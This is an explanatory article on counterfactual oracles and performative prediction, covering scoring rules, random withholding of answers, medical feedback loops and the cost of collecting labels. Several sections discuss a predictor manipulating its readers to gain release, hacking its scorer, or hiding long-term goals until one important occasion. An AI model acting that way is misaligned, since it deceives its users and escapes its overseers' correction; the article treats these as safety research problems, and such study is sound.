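# Counterfactual labels for questions whose answers have far-reaching consequences

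## Answers that change what they predict

A counterfactual label is the outcome a question would have had if nobody had read an AI system's answer to it. The idea comes from research on using very capable AI systems safely by restricting them to answering questions. Such a system cannot act directly, but people act on its answers, so the answers can change the events they are about. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that a capable system would use its answers to manipulate its users, and proposed rewarding it only for predicting the world in which its answer stays hidden. It then has nothing to gain from influencing its readers. Training still needs outcomes from that world, which are much easier to obtain for some questions than for others.

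### Predictors, labels and training

A predictor, which many papers call an oracle, is an AI system whose only output is an answer to a question. Developers usually build one by supervised training. They collect questions whose correct answers, called labels, they already know. In image recognition, for example, the question is a picture and the label is a description of the main object in it. The system answers each question, and the developers compare its answer with the label and adjust the system's internal parameters slightly so that it would have done better. After many rounds, the system can also answer questions that were not in the collection.

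This procedure assumes that the label does not depend on the answer. That is true for pictures, since a photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat whatever the system answers. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a case where the assumption fails. An online system predicts share prices and receives its labels after traders have acted on its predictions. If it predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week, and traders trust it enough, the company may quickly go bankrupt, which makes the label zero and gives the system a perfect score. A prediction that helps cause the outcome it predicts is called self-fulfilling.

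A self-defeating prediction makes itself false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which keeps cases down. In the paper's simplified version, the government acts whenever the forecast probability of a wave exceeds one half, and acting always prevents the wave. Every possible forecast is then wrong, because a forecast above one half prevents the wave and any other forecast lets it happen.

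Economists and sociologists argued about predictions that change their own outcomes long before machine learning researchers did. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the debate over whether social events can be predicted at all back to Morgenstern in 1928 and Merton in 1948. In machine learning the subject is called performative prediction, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats as a shift in the data caused by deploying the model.

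A predictor can become more accurate by changing people's behaviour, even without a strategy for doing so. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between taking one box and taking two in five consecutive rounds. After each round, they saw the AI's prediction next to their choice. The system never updated its predictions. When it always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly over the rounds because the participants changed their behaviour. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy hardly changed, so the effect is not automatic even with the same people and the same task.

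*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* gives a definition that helps explain the difference between cases. A prediction is self-fulfilling when someone finds it credible enough to use, someone uses it, the predicted event is part of a system that is sensitive to that use, and the prediction comes true as a result. Rain forecasts meet the first two conditions every day but not the third, because using a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

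Influence is not always bad. Heitzig points out that people consult a predictor to be influenced by its answer, and locates the danger in the system's freedom to choose among several answers that would each come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that when users ask about future risks, they want a self-defeating prediction. The problem for training is narrower than influence in general. If the system's score depends on events that its answer can alter, training may favour answers for how they alter those events.

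### The outcome with and without the answer

Let o be the predictor's answer and F the outcome in question, such as a company's profit. F(o) is the outcome when people read the answer o, and F(unread) is the outcome when nobody reads it. The unread world is the whole course of events that leads to F(unread). F(o) and F(unread) are usually uncertain beforehand, so we can take their expectations, E[F(o)] and E[F(unread)]. The counterfactual label is F(unread).

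Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small simulation in which the two come apart. Investors and customers react to a profit forecast, and the company ends up with 70% of the profit it would have made anyway plus 60% of whatever the predictor said:

F(o) = 0.7 × F(unread) + 0.6 × o

If the company would have made 6 if nobody had read the answer, and the predictor answers 6, the actual profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The answer correctly gives the profit without readers but is 1.8 below the actual profit.

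A predictor that learned from the real profits instead would give higher and higher forecasts. If it answered 6, the profit would be 7.8, so it would answer 7.8 the next time the same situation came up, and the profit would then be 8.88. With repetition, its answers would approach 10.5, the one forecast in this example that stays correct after people have read it (a fixed point). The predictor would only be learning to match its labels, which move away from 6 because of its own earlier answers, and would never be trying to raise the profit.

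Nobody can observe both F(o) and F(unread) for the same question. People have to read an answer to use it, and once they have, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. Armstrong and O'Rourke get around this by hiding a few answers at random and learning only from those.

### Scoring rules, and what they assume

Training also needs a formula that turns an answer and an outcome into a score. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is highest when the predictor reports its true expectation (or, for an event that may or may not happen, its true probability). The most familiar one is the squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)². To see that it is proper, write m for E[F] and suppose for the moment that F does not depend on o. Then

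E[(F − o)²] = Var(F) + (m − o)²

where Var(F), the variance, measures how widely the outcome scatters around its expectation. The predictor can do nothing about the variance. It can bring the other term down to zero, and only by answering m. If a profit will be 2 or 10 with equal chances, the answer 6 has an expected squared error of 16, and the answer 7 has one of 17.

Squared error belongs to a large family of proper scoring rules. For any strictly convex, differentiable function g, Armstrong and O'Rourke give the proper rule S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where o is the prediction and F is the quantity predicted. If m is the expected value of F, the expected score is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the expected score is highest when o = m. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives the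 predictor the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Developers use the same formula, with the sign reversed, to train large language models.

All of this rests on an assumption that McCarthy spelled out in 1956, as Boeken and colleagues recall: neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Without it, the expected squared error becomes

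E[(F(o) − o)²] = Var(F(o)) + (E[F(o)] − o)²

and now the variance depends on the answer as well. A predictor can improve its score by being accurate, or by making the world easier to predict. The worthless share is an extreme case of the latter, because the price of a bankrupt company is very easy to forecast.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes a probability p that a bank's customers will all rush to withdraw their money. Readers react to the forecast, which makes the true probability p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). If the newspaper announces 10%, the chance of a run is 10%, so the forecast is accurate, and its expected squared error is 0.09. If it announces that a run is certain, the chance rises to 94.6% and the expected squared error falls to 0.054, the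 lowest possible. Squared error is a proper score, yet a predictor that minimises it here exaggerates the chance of a run and very probably ruins the bank.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem. For every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only the true report is optimal), there are situations with exactly one accurate answer in which some other answer scores better. How much this matters in practice depends on the training method. A method that tries out answers and reinforces the high-scoring ones can find the exaggerated forecast. A method that treats each recorded label as fixed and moves the answer towards it does not search for answers that influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this second type end up at or near predictions that are accurate once announced. But in the bank example, a forecast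 of 90% is also accurate once announced, so these methods could still produce a forecast that causes the run.

The original argument holds again if the label is F(unread). By definition, nobody reads the answer in the unread world, so the expectation and variance of F(unread) don't depend on o, and the best report is E[F(unread)].

### Models that stay accurate while doing harm

Checking whether a predictor remains accurate once it is in use can mislead, as an example from medicine shows. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) considers a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The hospital trains a model on past records to predict who will live another six months, then treats only patients with a good prognosis.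 Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse prognosis, but they are also the ones radiotherapy helps.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive the six months with or without treatment. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive with treatment but only 20 without. The model learns to predict 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second, and the hospital stops treating patients whose predicted survival is below 50%.

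| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share of survivors whom the model had rated higher | 60 of 100 | 60 of 80 |
| Share of deaths the model had rated lower | 60 of 100 | 80 of 120 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups, here those who survive and those who die. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the model gives only two predictions, the AUC equals the average of the two shares above it in the table, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in the appendix to their 2023 preprint. The AUC is higher than before even though twenty more people have died.

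This result is theoretical and supported by simulations, not patient data. In the simulations, the harmful cases did not require extreme treatment effects, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Checking calibration (the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) would have caught the problem here, because the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But a model also loses calibration when it helps patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning system for dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the system appears to have overestimated the risk. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a model that is well calibrated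 both before and after its introduction has made no important difference to any patient.

Counterfactual labels would have helped with retraining. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts 9% survival for a certain group of transplant patients with lung failure, under a rule that denies artificial oxygenation of the blood to anybody below 10%. The patients go without it and die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. Labels from patients whose doctors had not seen the prediction would have prevented that drop. Such labels would not have saved the cancer patients, because the figures of 60% and 40% were already correct for a world where nobody had seen the predictions and everybody got radiotherapy. The harm came from reading those figures as advice about whom to treat.

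### Three questions to compare

Three questions will serve as examples from here on. Will it rain in a given town tomorrow? What profit will a given company make next quarter? Which climate policy would give the best result in fifty years?

| | Rain | Profit | Climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon (time until the outcome can be observed) | One day | About three months, plus the wait for the accounts | Fifty years |
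| Similar questions | One per town per day | Thousands of companies, four times a year | Very few |
| Reach of the answer | Umbrellas and picnics | Investors, lenders, customers, staff | Laws and industries in many countries |
| Checking the outcome | Rain gauge | Published accounts | Disputed, and partly impossible |

For rain, F(o) and F(unread) are practically the same, so an ordinary weather record already provides the counterfactual label. The distinction starts to matter for the profit question, but its horizon is short and there are many comparable cases.

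The dimensions in the table are often correlated, because a longer horizon gives an answer more time to spread. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who therefore predicted only a short way ahead, before any new health measures could have much effect. But the correlation doesn't always hold. No human reaction will change a solar eclipse fifty years from now, and a forecast of a bank run may affect whether it happens within an afternoon.

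The climate question is difficult on every count. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar question with a horizon of a hundred years, and note that waiting for the result would probably be too slow for training and that following bad advice could do harm in the meantime. Even after waiting fifty years, people in the unread world could observe only how the climate policy they adopted turned out. Whether it was the best policy also depends on how the rejected policies would have done and on what counts as a good result, and no instrument will have recorded either of these.

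## Observing the label by withholding the answer at random

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their counterfactual oracle for a worst case, a predictor of unlimited intelligence that can only answer questions. They assume that at least one possible answer would get it released, for instance by tricking its readers, and that release would bring it the maximum reward. Switching the predictor off before anybody reads its answer removes the gain from such an answer. But if every answer then gets the same reward, the predictor has no reason to give a useful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore score a small random share of the answers and make sure that nobody ever reads those.

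### One episode, step by step

1. Somebody asks for the value of F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the predictor gives an answer o.
2. A random draw determines whether the withholding event E occurs. Its probability, ε, is small.
3. If E does not occur, the operators give the predictor a reward of 0 and shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
4. If E occurs, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome, takes the value of F from a source chosen in advance, and pays the reward S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

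Let I_E be 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

R = I_E × S(F, o)

and its expected value is

E[R] = ε × E[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − ε) × 0

(The E after the bar is the withholding event, and the E before the brackets is the expectation.) Since ε is positive and does not depend on o, the best answer maximizes the expected score in withheld episodes. Nobody reads the answer in those episodes, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o. The assumption behind proper scoring rules therefore holds again, and the best answer is E(F | E).

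E(F | E) equals the expected counterfactual label, E[F(unread)], because the draw is random, which makes the withheld episodes resemble the control group of a clinical trial. If the operators withheld answers only in quiet weeks, E(F | E) would instead be the expected profit in quiet weeks.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow several questions in one episode, with a reward of I_E times the sum of the scores. In another version, the predictor names the most likely value x of some variable and states its probability o, which is scored against 1 if the variable equals x and 0 if it doesn't. Here the convex function g that generates the scoring rule also has to be increasing, so that the predictor does best by naming the most likely value. For example, a company might have a 60% chance of a profit, a 30% chance of breaking even and a 10% chance of a loss. If the predictor states the true probability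 of the outcome it names, its expected score is g(o). With g(o) = o², that is 0.36 for naming the profit, 0.09 for breaking even and 0.01 for the loss.

Under ordinary squared error, the predictor would do best by naming the least likely outcome, because the expected error is o(1 − o), which is 0.24 for the profit, 0.21 for breaking even and 0.09 for the loss. Squared error is proper for a fixed question, but here the predictor also chooses which event its probability is about, and unlikely events are easy to predict. Withholding the answer does not prevent this, because the predictor makes the question easier without influencing anybody.

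### The experiment with 26 companies

The profit simulation from the previous section had 26 fictional companies, numbered 1 to 26. If nobody read the forecast, company i made a profit of 26 − i, so the profits ran from 25 down to 0. If people read it, the earlier formula for F(o) applied. The predictor was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input was a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 in the position of the company in question and 0 everywhere else. The network learned only from episodes in which the forecast was withheld.

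Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted two error curves against the number of withheld episodes. The mean squared error fell to zero in withheld episodes but not in read episodes, because the network had learned to predict what the profit would be if nobody read its answer.

We can work out where the second curve should level off. Once the network has learned the unread profit f, it answers f, and the company then makes 0.7f + 0.6f = 1.3f, so the forecast is too low by 0.3f.

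| Company | Unread profit and forecast | Profit once people read the forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 32.5 | 56.25 |
| 13 | 13 | 16.9 | 15.21 |
| 20 | 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 |
| 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean of f² over the 26 companies is 5525 / 26 = 212.5. If questions about all companies are equally common, the error in read episodes should therefore level off near 0.09 × 212.5 ≈ 19.1. Both curves can fall a long way before then, because a network that answered 0 for every company would have a mean squared error of 212.5 in withheld episodes and about 104 in read ones.

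The network could eliminate the remaining 19.1 only by forecasting the fixed point, which is 1.75 times the unread profit. It would then be wrong in every withheld episode except those about company 26, so the 19.1 is not a failure to learn. The experiment confirms that a network trained on withheld episodes learns to forecast the unread profits. It does not test the design's safety, since a network that maps 26 inputs to 26 numbers cannot plan to manipulate anybody.

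### Incentive and ability in a diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes almost the same procedure as a choice between two modes. After somebody submits the question, the operators flip a biased coin to choose the mode. In read mode, they read the answer and set the reward to 0 whether or not the answer is right. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer. Once the correct answer is known, a machine compares it with the unread answer and sets the reward to 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The best answer under this reward is the most likely outcome, whereas under Armstrong and O'Rourke's scoring rules it is the expected value. The only requirement is that the correct answer eventually becomes known, as with the paper's example of a stock price one week later.

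Everitt, Ortega and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show why the procedure works. The diagram has one node each for the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward, and an arrow wherever one influences another. In ordinary use, an arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and react. The question, the answer and the state of the world each have an arrow to the reward. According to a theorem in the paper, a system that makes a single decision has an incentive to influence a node exactly when a chain of arrows leads from that node to the reward, after deleting any arrows that bring the system information it has no use for. The predictor in ordinary use therefore has an incentive to influence the world, and can do so through its readers.

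The predictor never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world through its answer. Read mode removes the incentive by cutting every arrow into the reward. Reward mode keeps the incentive but cuts the arrow from the answer to the world, so the predictor can't act on it.

In their later paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues draw the objective behind this procedure as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world. Both copies start from the same question and background conditions. In the actual copy, people read the answer, so an arrow leads from it to the state of the world. The other copy lacks this arrow because nobody reads the answer there. The reward depends on how the answer compares with the state of the world in the unread copy. No chain of arrows runs from the actual world to the reward, so there is no incentive to influence the actual world.

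A twin network scores every answer, including those people have read, against the outcome that would have occurred if nobody had read it. Nobody can compute that score directly, because only one of the two worlds happens. Withholding replaces it with scores from a random selection of questions, and the expected score for any given answer is the same. Both diagrams also build in some of the assumptions that critics have attacked. Each contains one decision, with no later episodes, and the answer affects the reward only by being compared with the outcome.

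### What a random sample guarantees

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, arrived at a similar scheme from ordinary machine learning. His *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* lists two familiar problems with training a system on labelled data before deploying it: the world drifts away from the training data, and the data may contain accidental correlations that don't hold in use. Ideally, the training data would be a random subset of the cases the system meets in use, and training would never stop. In counterfactual oversight, any decision may therefore become a training example. After the system has decided, a random draw determines whether the decision is used for training, in which case a human supplies the label.

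If the system cannot predict the draw, the labelled cases cannot differ noticeably from the unlabelled ones, so a system that does well on the labelled cases must also do well on the others. If a predictor gives bad answers to one question in ten, the chance that a random sample of 50 questions includes none of them is about 0.5%. For a fault that affects one question in a thousand, that chance is about 95%, so the guarantee is much stronger for average performance than for rare failures.

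For a counterfactual oracle, "doing well" means giving an answer close to the outcome that would occur if nobody read it. In the experiment with 26 companies, the network's answers are as close to the profits that would occur unread in episodes where people read the answer as in episodes where it is withheld. The guarantee does not cover the gap of 0.3f between the answers people read and what happens afterwards.

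Christiano thinks the full scheme is more than most applications need, and would be surprised if researchers ever had to choose their training cases with a cryptographically secure random number generator. He finds the scheme useful mainly for checking that supervised learning has a robust version to fall back on in extreme cases.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal is a form of online supervised learning in which withholding an answer means selecting that episode for training. The predictor learns from labels instead of maximising a reward. A withheld answer stays in a protected store until the label exists, so that it can't affect the label, but people may still look at the question. The system keeps learning while in use, so it can adapt when the world changes.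 Wei Dai warns that a system built with current methods might perform very badly while it adapts, perhaps even harmfully.

Learning from labels also makes it clear that the predictor should not be updated in read episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula gives these episodes a reward of 0, while their experiment doesn't learn from them. When the reward is negative squared error, 0 is a perfect score, so a method that reinforces high-scoring answers would reinforce every answer that is read. This favours no particular answer, because the draw doesn't depend on the predictor's answer, but it adds noise, which skipping the update avoids.

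### A draw that the predictor cannot foresee

The random draw has to come after the answer, because the guarantee fails if the predictor can tell which answers the operators will withhold. Suppose the operators always withhold answers to questions that arrive at night. A predictor could then answer accurately at night and manipulate its readers during the day without losing any score, and nothing in training would correct the daytime answers.

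The predictor must not be able to influence the draw either. With squared error, a withheld answer gets a negative score unless it is exactly right, while a read answer always gets 0. A reward-maximising predictor that could affect the draw would therefore try to have its answers read. Adding a large constant to the score for withheld answers would make it try to have them withheld instead.

The operators must also prevent any trace of a withheld answer from reaching the outside world. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, states this condition for a version of the design without a reward, after Christiano asked whether the reward was necessary. In this version, a predictor receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Whenever the operators withhold a prediction, they add a special signal to the series. The predictor always gives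 its best forecast on the assumption that this signal has just appeared, even when it has not. If no information leaks, the probability of each possible next observation, given the past observations and the signal, does not depend on the prediction.

This version also provides a rough check for manipulation. Operators can compare the forecast that assumes the answer is withheld with the one that doesn't. A large difference shows that the prediction could strongly affect its own outcome. Operators should be careful with the second forecast, because a predictor that doesn't assume withholding selects predictions that come true once people have read them.

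Even without a leak, people may notice that an answer is missing. If a bank publishes the predictor's profit forecast every quarter, investors may infer something from its absence in one quarter. The label then describes a world where investors expected a forecast and didn't get one, which may differ from a world where the bank had never used a predictor. The predictor still gains no new way to influence its label, because the forecast is withheld regardless of what it said. A second predictor that answers the same question in public would be a bigger problem, because its answer would influence the label that the first one learns from.

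### Can the predictor hack its own scorer?

The derivation assumes that the score faithfully compares the answer with the outcome. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the score comes from a physical system, which the predictor's output can affect. Making the scorer very hard to hack would return us to the original problem of confining a system that is looking for ways to harm us. As an example of how a scoring system can fail, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention a 2014 demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game makes it run arbitrary code. An AI player could in principle use this to give itself a high score without finishing the game.

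Wei Dai replied that a scorer can be very simple, storing the answer with minimal processing and later computing its distance from an independently produced label. This seems much harder to exploit than a human reader. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its error, does not optimise for hacking the scorer. He regards the remaining danger as one of inner alignment, the problem of whether the trained system pursues its training objective. A predictor that hacked its scorer would escape further correction, but so would any system that tampered with its training in some other way.

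Wei Dai then considered two systems that training might produce. One minimises the real distance between its answer and the label, and the other minimises whatever number the scorer outputs. They behave identically in every episode without hacking, so their scores can't be used to tell them apart. He soon noticed that the first isn't safe either, because it could also reduce the distance by changing the label, if it found a way. Training would have to produce a system that treats the label as beyond its influence even when it isn't, which he called a rather unnatural kind of agent. He had originally claimed in his post that a simple scorer rules out both hacking and self-fulfilling predictions, and he added a note that he had changed his mind.

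I_E × S(F, o) is therefore a sound objective, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether a trained system has adopted it. Christiano's point still means that ordinary training does not actively push a system towards hacking. Turner's objection is more serious for methods that search widely for high rewards, and for predictors capable enough to find weaknesses their developers missed.

Longer horizons make the scorer harder to protect. It has to stay secure for a day to score a prediction about tomorrow's rain, but would have to stay secure for fifty years to score one about the result of a climate policy. Wei Dai describes a predictor that expects a hostile government or another AI system to take control of its training signal, and therefore gives answers that benefit that future controller at its current user's expense.

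### Does the predictor care about later episodes?

The derivation also applies to one episode at a time. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered a prize for good questions to put to such a system, makes this an explicit condition. The predictor gets its reward by the end of the episode and is motivated only to do well in that episode.

Without this condition, the predictor could again benefit from answers that people read. A read answer earns nothing now, but it can change the world in which the predictor will face later questions. If a forecast drives several companies into bankruptcy, their profits next quarter will be easy to predict. A predictor that optimized for its future scores might give that forecast, even though it would score worse in the rare case that the operators withhold it. If ε is 1%, a forecast that is off by 3 has a squared error of 9 but is scored only one time in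 a hundred, so the expected penalty is 0.09.

Whether training would produce such a predictor depends partly on the learning algorithm. A commenter called Ofer argued that it would if the algorithm replaced all of a model's parameters with random ones whenever the model failed in an episode, and otherwise left them alone. The algorithm uses only the current episode to decide, but the models that last a long time are those that keep succeeding, including any that use one episode to make the next one easier. Wei Dai answered that gradient descent works differently, because each step reduces the error in the current episode and so moves away from parameters that reduce current accuracy to improve later results. Ofer agreed that the argument did not apply to gradient descent, but thought that it still applied to evolutionary algorithms. Christiano added that most algorithms in use are known to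 optimise performance within each episode, at least roughly.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, was less reassured because he thought systems with long-term goals may be simpler or easier for training to find, even if training doesn't reward those goals. When episodes take place in the real world, the boundary between them is artificial, and a system that has learned to plan ahead might keep planning past it. Wei Dai doubted that this applied to a supervised predictor, which gives one answer per episode and has no steps to plan over. In his view, gradient descent would keep reducing any far-sightedness that made the current answer worse.

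In the discussion of the contest, Hubinger also considered correcting the training objective by subtracting the average error on related questions from the error on each answer. This was meant to prevent copies of the predictor from all gaining by cooperating. But the subtracted average doesn't depend on the answer being scored, so its gradient is zero and training proceeds exactly as before. Hubinger took this as a sign that gradient descent does not distinguish between goals for one episode and goals that span many episodes.

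The two positions are compatible. As Wei Dai argued, gradient descent works against a predictor that visibly sacrifices accuracy in withheld episodes. It has no effect on a predictor's long-term goals if they have not yet reduced its accuracy, for example because it has never had a good opportunity to act on them. Random withholding would expose such a predictor if it manipulated often, but perhaps not if it waited for one important occasion.

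Christiano objected to the form of the debate. He argued that even if manipulation doesn't increase the reward, we can't conclude that a trained system won't manipulate, because that assumes the system is trying to get a high reward. He would prefer arguments about which systems training selects. The derivation of E(F | E) is an argument about incentives. The random-sample guarantee comes closer to what he asks for, because it doesn't depend on what the predictor is trying to do.

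### Questions that never enter the draw

The random-sample guarantee applies only to questions that could have been selected for labelling. If developers never withhold the answers to a certain kind of question, ε is 0 for that kind, and so is the expected reward for every answer. E(F | E) is undefined, because E never happens. The same is true in practice if they withhold an answer but never manage to score it.

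Withholding the answer is not always enough to produce a label. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The predictor has an incentive to answer well only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is withheld. During the contest, Armstrong reminded entrants that every question needs an automated way of checking the answer, because some had misunderstood the design. According to the contest announcement, users of such a predictor can no longer ask whatever they like.

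Questions about rain and quarterly profits easily meet these conditions, but the climate question does not, because its horizon is fifty years. Developers could leave such questions out of the draw and still ask the predictor about them. But the labelled questions would then no longer be a random sample of all the questions, and the predictor could recognise an unscored question from its subject alone, however unpredictable the draw was for the rest. A predictor that has learned from thousands of company profits might still answer well about climate policy, but its record on profits would not guarantee it.

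## How many labels withholding can supply, and at what cost

If users ask q questions a year and the operators withhold each answer with probability ε, they can expect εq counterfactual labels a year. The horizon h does not change this rate, but it delays every label by h years, because nobody can score an answer before the outcome has happened. After t years of operation, the expected number of labels is

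εq × (t − h)

once t exceeds h, and zero until then. The average wait for the first label is 1/(εq) + h years, which is the time until the draw first selects a question plus the time until its outcome.

### Weekly questions and ten-year questions

Suppose the operators withhold a random 1% of answers. A predictor that answers 10,000 questions a year about events one week ahead then gets about 100 labels a year, and the first arrives after about 11 days on average. A predictor that answers 20 questions a year about events ten years ahead gets 0.2 labels a year. Its first label arrives after about 15 years on average, because it takes about five years for the operators to withhold an answer and another ten to learn the outcome. There is about a 13% chance that they withhold none of the 200 answers from the first ten years, which would leave the developers without a label even after twenty years.

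The profit question is close to the weekly case. If 2,500 companies report four times a year, there are again 10,000 questions a year, although the first label takes a little over three months, plus the wait for the accounts. The climate question is worse than the ten-year case. If governments asked one such question a year, with a fifty-year horizon, the expected wait for the first label would be 150 years.

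Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one draw, which makes the labels arrive in batches but does not increase the average supply. If all 20 of a year's ten-year questions share a draw, the expected wait until the operators withhold any answers rises from five years to a hundred.

A label for a question with a ten-year horizon arrives ten years after the question was asked. Developers can still put the old question to the current predictor and compare its answer with the label, because a label from the unread world doesn't depend on what the predictor answered. But they have to keep the ten years of later information away from the predictor, since that information may include the outcome. The questions people asked ten years ago are also not a random sample of the ones they ask today.

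### How many error-free labels are enough?

If a predictor fails on a share p of all questions, the chance that n randomly selected labels reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, developers need enough labels, none of them revealing a failure, to bring this chance down to 5%. That takes about 3/p labels, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a failure rate of 1%, developers need about 300 labels.

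| | Weekly questions | Ten-year questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a year | 10,000 | 20 |
| Labels a year at 1% withholding | 100 | 0.2 |
| Expected wait for the first label | 11 days | 15 years |
| Expected wait for 300 labels | 3 years | 1,510 years |
| The same if nobody reads any answer | 18 days | 25 years |

As the last row shows, even if the operators withheld every answer to the ten-year questions, and so got no use out of the predictor, they would need 25 years to collect 300 labels. At 1% withholding, they can expect two labels after 20 years, which would rule out only failure rates above about 78% even if both were error-free.

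In practice 300 is a low estimate. If one of the labels shows a failure, the developers need about 475 to support the same claim. To lower the bound to one failure in a thousand, they need about 3,000, which takes thirty years even with the weekly questions. The rule also works only if a single label settles whether an answer was a failure. A company's loss does not refute a forecast that gave the company a 70% chance of making a profit, so developers would have to check forecasts like this in groups. Finally, the developers have to keep the predictor the same while the labels come in, because further training would make it a different system from the one they started testing.

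### Learning from few labels

Rare labels make training noisier as well as slower. In the earlier example, the profit will be 2 or 10 with equal chances, so the best forecast is 6 and every label is 4 away from it. If a predictor learns by averaging the labels from n comparable cases, its typical error is 4/√n, which is 2.8 with two labels and 0.4 with 100. The predictor needs 64 labels to reduce this error to 0.5, where it can begin to distinguish a correct answer of 6 from an answer of 7. The weekly questions supply 64 labels in about eight months, and the ten-year questions in about 330 years.

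Giving each rare label more weight doesn't help. Let u be the adjustment to one of the predictor's parameters that a question would lead to if it had a label. To learn as fast on average as if every question had one, developers would have to divide each adjustment by ε, and make no adjustment when the answer was read. The average adjustment is then E[u], as intended, but its variance is

E[u²]/ε − (E[u])²

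At 1% withholding, the first term is a hundred times as large as it would be if every question had a label. One company's unusual quarter would shift the predictor as much as a hundred ordinary labels. Developers can keep the adjustments small instead, but then the predictor learns a hundred times more slowly.

### The price of a label

Each label requires withholding an answer that somebody wanted to read. Let v be the value of reading an answer compared with having none. The operators give up εqv a year to get εq labels, so they lose v per label whatever the withholding rate. The loss depends on the question, since withholding a forecast of tomorrow's rain might spoil a picnic, but withholding a warning of a bank run gives up the chance to prevent the run.

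By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p labels, which cost about 3v/p if each answer is worth v. The cost is higher for important questions because their answers are worth more and users will tolerate fewer failures. If an answer is worth $1,000 and a failure rate of 1% is acceptable, the 300 labels cost $300,000. If an answer is worth $10 million and users insist on fewer than one failure in a thousand, the 3,000 labels cost $30 billion.

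The operators can't replace the withheld answer by asking a second predictor, because its answer would influence the label. They also have to keep the withheld answer hidden until the outcome is known, and by then it is usually useless.

In an emergency, operators would be tempted to override the random draw and read a withheld answer. If they always did so when the stakes were high, the withholding probability for high-stakes questions would be zero, and the predictor would have no labels for them. It would be better to set a lower rate for important questions in advance, such as 0.1% instead of 1%, and keep to it. Developers can correct for the different rates by weighting each label by the inverse of its withholding rate, but a label from an important question then counts 1,000 times, which adds noise.

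### Advice that nobody has read

Questions about rainfall or a company's published accounts get labels whether or not anybody reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke's question of whether a medical treatment will work gets a label only if somebody tests the treatment. Doctors can run the test without reading the answer, because the question already names the treatment. But each label requires a trial, and some trials will test treatments that the predictor correctly predicted would fail.

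A label is harder to get when the question is which treatment to use, because doctors can't follow an answer they haven't read. The outcome then shows how well their own choice worked. A machine could read the answer and order the treatment automatically, but then the answer would affect the outcome in the episodes used for scoring, and the argument for withholding would no longer hold. This may be acceptable when the choice is between three approved drugs, since the predictor can influence only which of them a patient gets, but for the climate question the machine would have to impose laws that nobody had read.

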